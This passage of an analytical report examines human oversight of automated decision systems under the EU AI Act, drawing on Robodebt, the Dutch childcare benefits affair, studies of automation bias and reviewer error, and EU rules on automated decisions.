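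The bank also owes her a reason. Telling her that it refuses 40% of applicants and treats women and men alike doesn't explain her own refusal. If nobody has looked at her application, the bank may have to work out an explanation after she complains, and it could discover only then that it has none.

Evidence gets harder to find as time passes. A reviewer who examines a case promptly can ask for a missing payslip while the employer still has it, and can record why they agreed with the system. Years later, the applicant may have to reconstruct her finances from memory. This happened to people in Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which reclaimed welfare payments from several years earlier. Richard Glenn, who investigated complaints about the Australian government as Acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, pointed out in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017) that the tax office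 required people with simple tax affairs to keep their records for only two years. One man whose case he examined could not get payslips because his former employer was no longer in business.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and relied on a calculation that was often wrong. Welfare payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the scheme divided a year's income evenly between the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Someone who could not explain the difference received a demand for repayment.

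Suppose a man earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. If the tax data did not record when he stopped working, the system would assign $1,000 to each of the year's 26 fortnights. He would then appear to have concealed $13,000.

Managers had figures that looked good. According to extracts from the official inquiry in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the department planned about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17, up from about 20,000 a year under the manual process, and judged the scheme by reviews completed and money saved. About 80% of the letters it sent led to a debt. Critics called the other 20% an error rate. Glenn rejected this because those people had only been asked to explain a discrepancy, and the share was about the same as under the manual process.

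He was right about the 20%, but the 80% did not show that the debts were correct, because a debt counted towards it whether the amount was exact or ten times too high. The individual files Glenn examined were much more informative. On reassessment, one debt of $5,874.53 and another of $3,777.43 fell to zero, and a third fell from $2,203.24 to $332.21. These people had complained, so their cases were not typical. But the department could not say what was typical, because it had not modelled how many debts were too high or by how much. Glenn suggested testing a sizeable sample.

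The department had already done something similar. A government summary of the inquiry's report, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, describes an internal analysis from 2014 in which just over 95% of the debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff had calculated by hand. In a pilot the next year, about 60% of people did not respond to the department, so it would have to rely on averaging for them. The 95% figure shows that totals could reveal the fault, but it came from comparing the system's results with individual calculations, and managers did not use it to judge success.

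Human review existed but often failed. Before the online system was ready, staff worked through 100,000 discrepancies by hand using the same approach. Later, the woman with the debt of $5,874.53 explained that she had left her job in November 2010 and sent in bank statements and an employment contract. A compliance officer wrongly decided that she had worked there all year. In 2017, an employee alleged to a journalist that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already provided. A reviewer under that restriction can confirm that the system applied its rule, but not that the person owes the money.

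The government eventually repaid $746 million to some 381,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek a review, and that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit such systems for fairness and bias. It makes sense to do both, because a review can correct one person's debt, while an audit can find a pattern that no single complainant knows about.

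Robodebt was not technically an AI system, as the lawyer Raymond Sun notes in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. It is also an imperfect test of oversight because, although better monitoring would have given managers more information, some already had enough to know that they should stop. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

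### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, the tax authority treated thousands of parents as fraudsters over mistakes in their claims for childcare benefit. NL Times (2020) reported that parents could come under suspicion for filling in a document incorrectly or paying too little of their own contribution, and that dual nationality counted against them. They lost the benefit without being told why and had to repay what they had already received.

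*Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, found that the authority administered the benefit as a "mass process". It acted against whole groups of parents under what officials called the "80-20" approach, accepting the risk that some of them had obeyed the law. It also took an "all or nothing" approach to repayment, so a parent who had received €10,000 and underpaid their own share by €200 could have to return all of it. The law contained no hardship clause that might have allowed officials to make an exception.

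The inquiry found that officials too easily regarded errors as fraud, so a rising total of fraud cases could have looked like success even though some were honest mistakes. Individual files could have shown whether a parent had invented a childminder or forgotten a signature. The information that reached ministers was also often incomplete or late.

The inquiry blamed legislators, officials and judges, not an AI system. Its remit excluded the risk profiles that used nationality, so it is not good evidence of how much software contributed. The number of victims is also uncertain. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) cites people closely involved who say the finance ministry compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims.

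Unlike the managers of Robodebt, who had plenty of totals, the Dutch authorities had individual cases and failed to see how widespread the problem was. In 2017, the National Ombudsman published a report on several hundred families who had lost their benefit and had to repay earlier payments. Officials regarded the affair as an isolated case they had already resolved. Two further reports established only in March 2020 that the problems went wider and that the law itself was too rigid.

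The courts had also examined cases one by one. A judge hearing a parent's appeal could consider that parent's circumstances, which most overseers of an automated system cannot do. Yet the inquiry found that for years the administrative courts applied the rules more harshly than the law required, and that until October 2019 they set aside the general principles of good governance that should have protected people in need. Individual review did little to help parents while the judges believed they had to uphold the full repayment.

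## How well people catch errors when they review cases

People who review an AI system's outputs one by one miss many of its mistakes. In some recent experiments, they missed well over half of the errors that were hard to spot. This weakens the case for having someone check every output, but it does not show that an organisation could stop checking without losing much. On the evidence so far, organisations do better to review fewer cases carefully, and probably also to tell reviewers afterwards what they missed.

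### Professionals who oversaw biased recommendations

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, that tested whether professionals correct a discriminatory AI. The 1,411 participants worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each reviewed 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. Participants earned more if they chose well.

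About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers warned this group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

Warning professionals about the generic AI's bias did not help much, because they followed it as readily as others followed the fair AI. Professionals who decided alone preferred women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The bias therefore affected decisions even though the professionals saw every case, knew about the bias and could overrule the AI each time.

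The professionals ignored much of the AI's useful advice, although its bias still influenced their decisions. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most of them would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore diagnose algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to take an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias.

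People in the study chose someone to do sums, which is not much like choosing a colleague, and their choices had no lasting consequences. The bias was also visible only across many cases, and counting the women selected would have revealed it. The study is therefore at least as much evidence for aggregate monitoring as against case review. In its summary, the European Commission (2025) rightly concludes only that human oversight by itself is not enough to prevent discrimination.

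### Why people stop looking

Even diligent reviewers can develop automation bias. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that when a system works reliably, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks. If the pay-rise system is right 99 times in 100, a reviewer who approves everything unread will also be right 99 times in 100, and will have more time for other work. If nothing bad happens for a while, the reviewer may develop what the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey called "learned carelessness".

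*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, someone follows the system's wrong advice despite having evidence against it. In an error of omission, they fail to act because the system did not prompt them. Errors of omission are the bigger danger for an overseer who waits for alerts.

*Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, so expertise protected them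 only partly. These figures do not carry over directly to practice, because the suggestions were simulated and a hospital would be unlikely to keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time.

Other results are less alarming. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Workers whose first three figures were all correct checked the next seven just as well as workers whose first three were all wrong, though three cases may be too few to make anyone complacent. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field, and when such studies did find the bias, it was much weaker.

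*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, found no sign in the doctors' notes that they had simply adopted the chatbot's assessments. This is a good reason not to assume that loan officers behave like online workers paid by the task. But the trial tested for copying rather than missed errors, so it is little evidence of how many mistakes an attentive expert would catch.

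### What Article 14(4)(b) requires

Article 14(4)(b) requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier note that this is the only psychological bias the AI Act names, and that as far as they know, no earlier EU law expressly mentions one. They see a considerable risk that providers will try to meet the duty just by notifying overseers, for example with a paragraph in the manual. The Joint Research Centre's warning was roughly of this kind and had little effect.

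Laux and Ruschemeier read the provision as requiring measures that make the bias less likely, because Article 14(1) requires oversight to be effective. They also think deployers share this duty to the extent that deployers control the causes of the bias, such as workload and training. Both conclusions seem right, although the text could also be read as requiring less.

Proving a breach would be hard. Approving one wrong refusal does not establish that a reviewer has automation bias, because careful people make mistakes too. An authority would usually need to examine many decisions, some of which have no known right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that experts would have to judge from evidence of the review conditions, such as time stamps. If someone confirmed 200 refusals in ten minutes, the time stamps would be strong evidence of automation bias.

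They also warn that a provider worried about point (b) might design its system so that reviewers overrule it too often, and that these errors would also harm the people affected.

Under command-only oversight, the overseer lets every output through unseen and so relies on the system completely. This makes it a poor remedy for automation bias, even though an organisation might argue that someone who never sees an output cannot be swayed by it.

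### What reviewers miss

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues asked 36 people to write short programs with an AI coding agent. In some tasks, the researchers had the agent produce code that passed the automatic checks but broke one of the requirements. The participants corrected 28 of these 71 defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

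In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test, but much of it could not have exposed the fault. Some reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work. One faulty program ignored refunds, so a participant had to test a refund or read that part of the code to notice. For a deployer, a record of reviews is therefore weak evidence of oversight unless it includes what the reviewers looked at.

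Seeing the agent fail visibly made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They corrected 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive.

People catch some kinds of error far more often than others. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, workers corrected 82% of misspelt figures but only 31% of the errors they could not recognise without understanding the reporting rules. Similarly, a loan officer might notice a salary with an extra zero but miss that the system has treated parental leave as unemployment.

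In the experiment, workers rejected fewer figures when they also had to supply the right one. Accuracy did not suffer, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. An employer that requires a written justification for every override should therefore expect fewer overrides. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no difference. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors.

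These tasks were all artificial, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises oversight research for relying so much on such tasks. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) provides rare figures from real work, in which a person worked with a team of AI agents at an X-ray facility. In three experiments, the person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the worker agents' errors. The lead agent caught 41% to 48% of all errors, including many of its own. The person's checks were useful mainly for judging whether results made physical sense. There was no comparison group, so another person might have done much better or worse.

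### Watching totals and alarms also takes attention

Case reviewers make mistakes, but people who read totals can too, so a fair comparison allows for errors by both. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, automation bias in aviation and other monitoring work has led people to overlook problems that an automated system failed to flag. The comparison is loose because those systems did not use AI and a pilot has to react far faster than a personnel manager with a monthly report. Still, someone who has opened thirty unremarkable reports in a row will probably read the next one less carefully.

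*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also says that people who monitor a system and step in when needed depend on vigilance, which fades. It adds that someone who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance "sees individual harm late".

Overseers also have to interpret figures. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a provider that requires its system to select applicants from every group at a rate at least 80% of that for the most successful group. If the system selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the women's rate is only 75% of the men's, which breaks the rule. But if only ten women and ten men applied, the system selected three women and four men. An overseer might reasonably decide that nothing is wrong, or might explain away a real problem. The rule does not show which is the case, and EU discrimination law does not use a fixed percentage.

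Giving up case review may make overseers worse at reading totals over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that prolonged use of automated systems weakens the skills and awareness that overseers need. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation, which she called an irony of automation, that the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Their position paper is about AI agents and does not test human-in-command oversight. But a head of personnel who has not opened a file for three years may no longer know what a wrong refusal looks like, and so may find it hard to work out why refusals have jumped.

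### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues propose a general test. They take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk, and hold that an overseer is effective only if they meet four conditions:

- **Causal power:** they can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a suitable response.
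- **Self-control:** they can decide what to do and carry it out, which includes being able to keep their attention on the task.
- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risks, and do not have other aims that get in the way.

Each condition is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the system. The four arrangements compare roughly as follows:

| Arrangement | Causal power | Epistemic access | Self-control | Fitting intentions |
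|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Command only | Over the system | Knows the design, not what is happening | Nothing arrives to attend to | May see the role as a formality |
| 2. Command with aggregate monitoring | Over the system | Sees patterns, not individuals | Routine reports invite skimming | May want the figures to look good |
| 3. Selected case review | Over the system and the selected cases | Sees patterns and some individuals | Easiest to sustain if the workload is reasonable | May avoid overruling colleagues or the system |
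| 4. Full case review | Over every output | Sees every individual, but can miss patterns | Hardest to sustain when there are many cases | May want to clear the queue |

Human-in-command oversight without ongoing monitoring fails because the overseer lacks sufficient epistemic access, however able and conscientious they are. Reviewing every case gives people the most power over individual outputs, but they may be unable to use it when volume is high. The only obvious weakness of reviewing selected cases is that it misses the cases nobody selects, which is serious if the outputs are irreversible.

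Sterz and colleagues match their conditions to Article 14(4). Points (d) and (e) require causal power and self-control, points (a) and (c) require epistemic access, and point (b) concerns both self-control and epistemic access. Fitting intentions have little direct equivalent in the Act, which regulates what people do rather than what they want.

That omission could matter in practice. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must prevent unfair hiring but also invite only the best candidates, and who may feel that these aims conflict. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 people after their experiment and found that, when the two conflicted, interviewees put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. None of the four arrangements fixes this, because a manager with the wrong incentives can misuse a monthly report as easily as a case file.

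### The argument for dropping case review

In 2022, before the AI Act was passed, Ben Green argued that oversight policies assume, without evidence, that people can oversee algorithms effectively (recounted in Wilson, Swana and colleagues, *Humanwashing*, 2026). He thought such policies let public agencies adopt flawed systems and escape the blame. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues analysed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two would have done alone. They did worse in decision tasks but better in tasks where people created something. Combining the two also helped when the AI was no better than the people, and hurt when the AI was better.

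*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial from the same year that fits this pattern. Physicians scored 76% on diagnostic cases with a language model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. AI has improved a great deal since then, so there are now more tasks on which the reviewer is less accurate than the system. The later experiments mainly help explain how review fails: people check the wrong things, feel sure of the result, and can pass on a bias they have been warned about.

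A defender of human-in-command oversight could build on these findings:

1. Case review protects people only if reviewers catch errors.
2. Reviewers miss many errors, and they also overrule some correct outputs.
3. Review costs money and can create false confidence.
4. An overseer who follows totals can find and correct faults in the system itself.
5. So an organisation loses little by dropping case review.

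The first three premises are well supported, but reviewers who miss many errors can still catch some. In the exam example, the system wrongly expelled five students out of 4,000. A reviewer who did no better than the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* would still catch about two of those errors, while an overseer who followed only the trends would catch none. The reviewer might also clear a few students who had cheated, but that is a much smaller harm. The analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues compares overall performance, so it does not settle whether review is worthwhile when one kind of error is far worse than the other.

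Premise 4 is true only of some faults, and the overseer often cannot know the error rate without reviewing cases. Sterz and colleagues report that Green wanted institutions to have evidence that people can oversee a system before requiring that oversight, which differs from the defender's conclusion. If the evidence shows that people oversee a system poorly, that is at least as much a reason not to use the system as a reason to watch it less.

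#### Better design

Evidence is mixed on whether an organisation with poor reviewers can fix the problem by improving the review. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, gave 12 people a new interface for checking an AI agent's answers, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The participants found errors faster, but their accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, which means little in so small a study. Their confidence when they accepted a wrong answer also rose, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. An organisation that relied on staff surveys might well conclude that such an interface had improved oversight, even if accuracy had barely changed.

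Feedback looks more promising. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues told participants how they had done, and the share of hidden defects participants corrected rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain part of the gain. In the second round, participants targeted their checks better and understood the results better, but did not check more often. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they lacked this kind of feedback and asked for clearer guidance on when to override, both of which are fairly easy to provide.

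#### More time for fewer cases

Reviewers who look only at selected cases can spend more time on each. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the difference must be time spent correcting the code. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, so extra time and access to the evidence plausibly help reviewers catch errors.

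Some evidence suggests that reviewing only some cases can achieve a lot. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which two AI systems both reached a 76% reliability target when people reviewed 30% of one system's cases and 39% of the other's. That target is modest, and a bank or hospital would probably need to review more cases to reach a higher one.

Results also depend on which cases people review. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the review of payments in the main US food assistance programme. When people reviewed only cases flagged by an AI, 17 to 21 jurisdictions met their target for payment errors, depending on the assumptions. When people also did ordinary review of unflagged cases, 24 to 27 met it. With this combined method, 24 jurisdictions met their target even when reviewers corrected only 60% of the real errors the AI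 had flagged. This is only a simulation, but it illustrates why mediocre reviewers can still be useful, and why an organisation should not let the software choose every case they see.

The evidence supports this reply best. It favours reviewing selected cases over reviewing every case or relying on aggregate monitoring alone, at least where someone can correct the remaining errors later.

#### The claim to be heard

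If a system refuses someone a loan, they may want a person to consider their circumstances even if the system is more accurate. Experiments on error rates cannot settle whether the organisation should provide this, because that is a question about how it should treat people. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study thought they were valuable partly because they could assess an applicant's particular situation.

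Accuracy still matters, because being heard has little value if the reviewer cannot recognise a good objection. A reviewer who confirms a refusal in three seconds has not heard the person either. The claim therefore supports careful review for people who ask for it much more strongly than it supports requiring a reviewer to click to confirm every case.

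## Other EU rules that require a person to examine the individual case

Several EU laws entitle people to have a person consider their case, and an organisation can comply with Article 14 of the AI Act and still break them. Under Article 2(7) of the Act, EU data protection law continues to apply to AI systems, and according to recital 63, classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful. For systems that make decisions about people, the most important of these laws is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data.

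### Decisions that nobody takes part in

Article 22 of the GDPR applies when a decision about an individual rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects for that person or affects them significantly (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Such a decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The law firm Bristows notes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the Court of Justice treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people who have never invoked it.

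An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Under command only and command with aggregate monitoring, nobody looks at an output before it takes effect, so any output that amounts to a decision about someone is based solely on automated processing. Suppose the pay-rise system denies an employee €3,000 a year, which may well be a significant effect. The employer can hardly rely on consent, because employees are seldom free to say no. It could argue that the automated refusal was necessary for the employment contract, but a manager could have made the decision instead, which at present counts against that argument. The employer may therefore be breaking the GDPR even if it reads every monthly report that the provider asks for in its instructions.

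If an exception applies, Article 22 lets software make all the decisions, provided that someone can review a case and change the result when the person affected asks. This is selected case review in which the affected people choose the cases.

### How much a reviewer must do

Having an employee confirm each output became a riskier way to avoid Article 22 after the Court of Justice decided *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, which calculates how likely people are to pay their debts. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision.

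According to the law firm Michalsons, the Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency would have had no duty to the people it scored because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not have explained a score it had not calculated. The Court left the German court to determine whether a national exemption allowed the scoring.

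Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that human involvement did not help, because the people involved followed the score in almost all cases. That goes slightly further than the ruling, which classified SCHUFA's score, not a loan officer's refusal. The Court also took "almost all cases" from the German court's description without investigating it. A high rate of agreement is also ambiguous, because reviewers will seldom have reason to disagree with an accurate system.

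In a Dutch case, Uber's systems flagged four drivers for suspected fraud, and the company deactivated their accounts. According to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026), the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention for three of them. Uber had not heard the drivers or shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. A deployer that relies on human review to stay outside Article 22 should therefore keep evidence of the information and authority its reviewers had.

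It is less clear whether a right of veto is enough. Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a human in the loop, and they draw the line between a system that needs approval and one that gives a person limited time to object. If loan officers have an hour to veto each refusal before the bank sends it, and on a busy day they open only half of them, the other half are solely automated decisions. Where an officer read the file and deliberately let the refusal stand, it seems reasonable to count that as human involvement, but the bank would have to prove that it happened, so requiring approval would be simpler.

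### The proposal to relax Article 22

The Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025, in a part of the Digital Omnibus package separate from the regulation already adopted on AI. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed the apparent removal of that change from the Council's initial compromise.

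Another change, which matters more to the pay-rise system, would allow an organisation to treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. A later compromise text from May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, but its recitals would still allow this. Turki reports that Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposed change to the Uber case in a study for the European Trade Union Institute. They concluded that it would have strengthened Uber's position, because Uber could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers.

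The employer in the pay-rise example would benefit in the same way. It would still have to show why it needed to automate the decision. It would also still need someone to intervene on request, because the change affects when automated decisions are allowed, not what people can demand afterwards.

None of this is law yet. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the Parliament to agree its own in February. Negotiations between the two can begin only after that, so organisations should plan around the current Article 22 for now.

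### Explaining a decision

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision about them based on the output of an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. On request, the deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article sets no deadline for giving the explanation.

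Unlike Article 22, Article 86 also covers decisions that a person made with the system's help. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The Omnibus on AI did not postpone Article 86, but it will probably be of little use to people until the rules on high-risk classification apply in December 2027.

The GDPR has its own right to an explanation of solely automated decisions, which the Court of Justice clarified in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found that she could not afford it. The Court held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Sending her the algorithm would not be enough, because most people would not understand a complex formula. It might be enough to tell her how far different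 data would have changed the result, for example that she would have got the contract with two fewer late payments. If the credit agency thinks that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

Aggregate monitoring cannot satisfy either right, but neither necessarily requires anyone to have examined the case beforehand. Software could produce the comparison about late payments by itself, as long as the organisation kept the data it used. These rulings and rules therefore support keeping good records of individual cases more than they support human review. However, the explanation helps people decide whether to ask for a review, which the Court regarded as one of its main purposes.

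The pending data proposal could make such explanations harder to get. Turki reports that an employer might be able to resist a worker's request for personal data by arguing that the worker wanted evidence for an employment dispute.

### Consumer credit

The Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) gives consumers a stronger right, which national law has had to provide since 20 November 2026. Under Article 18(8), it applies whenever a lender's assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data, so a bank cannot avoid it by adding a loan officer to an otherwise automated procedure. The consumer can request a clear explanation, give their own point of view, and have the lender review both the assessment and the loan decision.

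When it rejects an application, the lender must also tell the consumer that it used automated processing, that they have a right to a human assessment, and how to contest the decision. This partly answers the objection that people do not complain because they do not know there is anything to complain about, but it does not help someone who reads the notice and wrongly assumes that the computer must be right.

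The workload should be manageable. The bank in the earlier example refuses 8,000 applications a month. If 5% of those applicants ask for a review and each review takes 20 minutes, the reviews take about 133 hours a month, which is less than one full-time job. But the bank still needs someone to do them, because an overseer who only follows the approval rate does not review individual applications.

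### Matches against passengers, faces and suspects

Some rules require a person to act before the system's output has any effect. Under the Passenger Name Record Directive of 2016, national authorities compare airline passengers' booking data with databases and with criteria that may indicate terrorism or serious crime. Article 6(5) requires someone to review every match individually "by non-automated means" before the unit that handles the data passes the match on to the police or another authority.

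In 2022, the Court of Justice interpreted this requirement strictly in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19). It noted that at least five out of six people the automated checks identified in 2018 and 2019 were false positives. As in Sweden, the error rate was known only because people had checked individual cases. Member states must give reviewers clear rules and objective criteria, and the authorities must keep records of the reviews. If the reviewer's conclusion differs from the automated result, the authorities must give preference to the reviewer's conclusion.

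The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that could change the criteria without human intervention. One reason was that people might be unable to understand why such a system had produced a match, which would make the individual review pointless. Aggregate monitoring could not replace that review because it cannot clear a particular passenger.

Article 14(5) of the AI Act also requires two people to check each remote biometric match before anyone acts on it. If cameras at a stadium scan 50,000 faces and the system produces 30 matches, the two people have to check those 30 matches but do not have to look for people the system missed.

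The word "separately" in the European Commission's text of the article suggests that the second person should form their own view rather than just approve the first person's. Recital 73 allows the system simply to record the two verifications in its logs, and Article 12(3) requires the logs to identify the people who made them. The check does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates. Because of the exception for law enforcement and border control, the check may also not apply where a false match could lead to an arrest.

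Article 5(1)(d), which has applied since February 2025, prohibits using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on their personality traits. The ban does not apply to a system that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. A detective who has a witness statement may therefore use software to help assess a suspect. A police force may not let the software pick suspects from their profiles and then have the detective approve the list, because the detective's assessment would not already rest on such facts. Monitoring overall arrest figures would not satisfy the exception, which requires both the facts and a human assessment of the individual.

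This requirement for human involvement is narrow because it is only a condition for exemption from a ban on predictions based solely on profiling or personality. A system that uses other evidence may fall outside the ban and not need the exemption.

### Platform work

The Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, is the most useful comparison because separate provisions require oversight of the whole system and human involvement in individual cases. It covers companies that organise work such as deliveries or taxi rides through automated systems. Many of those systems will also be high-risk under the AI Act, since Annex III includes systems that allocate tasks based on a worker's behaviour or decide whether to end a work relationship.

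Article 10, headed "Human oversight", requires platforms to oversee these systems and, at least every two years, to evaluate with workers' representatives how individual decisions affect workers. If the platform finds a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed someone's rights, it must take the steps necessary to avoid such decisions in future, which may include modifying or abandoning the system. This is almost exactly the corrective oversight in Wojdyło's argument. A delivery platform could do much of the evaluation with totals, for instance by comparing how often it suspends couriers in different areas, but it could rarely learn from totals that a particular decision had infringed someone's rights.

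Article 10(5) adds that any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's contract or account, or any other equally harmful decision, "shall be taken by a human being". The software may recommend suspending a courier for suspected fraud, but a person must decide before the suspension takes effect. This is human-in-the-loop oversight, and a platform cannot replace it with an evaluation every two years, however good.

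Article 11, headed "Human review", applies after the decision. Workers can obtain an explanation of any decision made or supported by an automated system and discuss it with a contact person who has the necessary competence and authority. For serious decisions, such as suspending a worker or refusing to pay for work, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review and must receive a reasoned written reply within two weeks.

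If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it. The platform must offer compensation where correction is impossible, so payment is not equivalent to reversal under the directive. The platform must also take steps to avoid similar decisions in future. The legislators evidently thought that the individual case still needed a remedy even if the platform fixed the system.

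The deadlines are poorly coordinated, because the platform must reply within two weeks of the worker's request but correct any infringement within two weeks of the original decision. If it suspends a courier on 1 March and she asks for a review on 12 March, its reply is due by 26 March, but the deadline for correcting the decision was 15 March.

Most of these rules also protect self-employed workers, although those who count as business users under another EU regulation cannot rely on Article 11. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2831* (2024). A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so if a member state has missed the deadline, a courier there generally cannot enforce Article 11 against a private platform until the national law is in place.

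### What these rules imply for Article 14

The rules differ in how much they ask of a person:

| Rule | Trigger | What a person must do | When | Is aggregate monitoring enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision with significant effects | Intervene, hear the person and reconsider; if no exception applies, take part in the decision | On request; if no exception applies, before the decision | No |
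| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decision based on the output of most Annex III systems | Ensure that the person gets an explanation | On request | No, but software could prepare the explanation |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Credit assessment that involves automated processing | Explain, hear the consumer and review | On request | No |
| Passenger Name Record Directive, Article 6 | Automated match | Check the match individually | Before passing it on | No |
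| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Remote biometric match | Two people confirm it separately | Before any action | No |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(d) | Crime-risk system that relies on the exemption for supporting a human assessment | Assess the person's involvement on the basis of facts | The facts must already support the assessment | No |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10(1) | Use of automated management systems | Evaluate the impact of decisions | At least every two years | Mostly |
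| Platform Work Directive, Article 10(5) | Suspension or similar decision | Take the decision | Before it takes effect | No |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Decision that a system took or supported | Explain it; review serious decisions | On request; reply to a review within two weeks | No |

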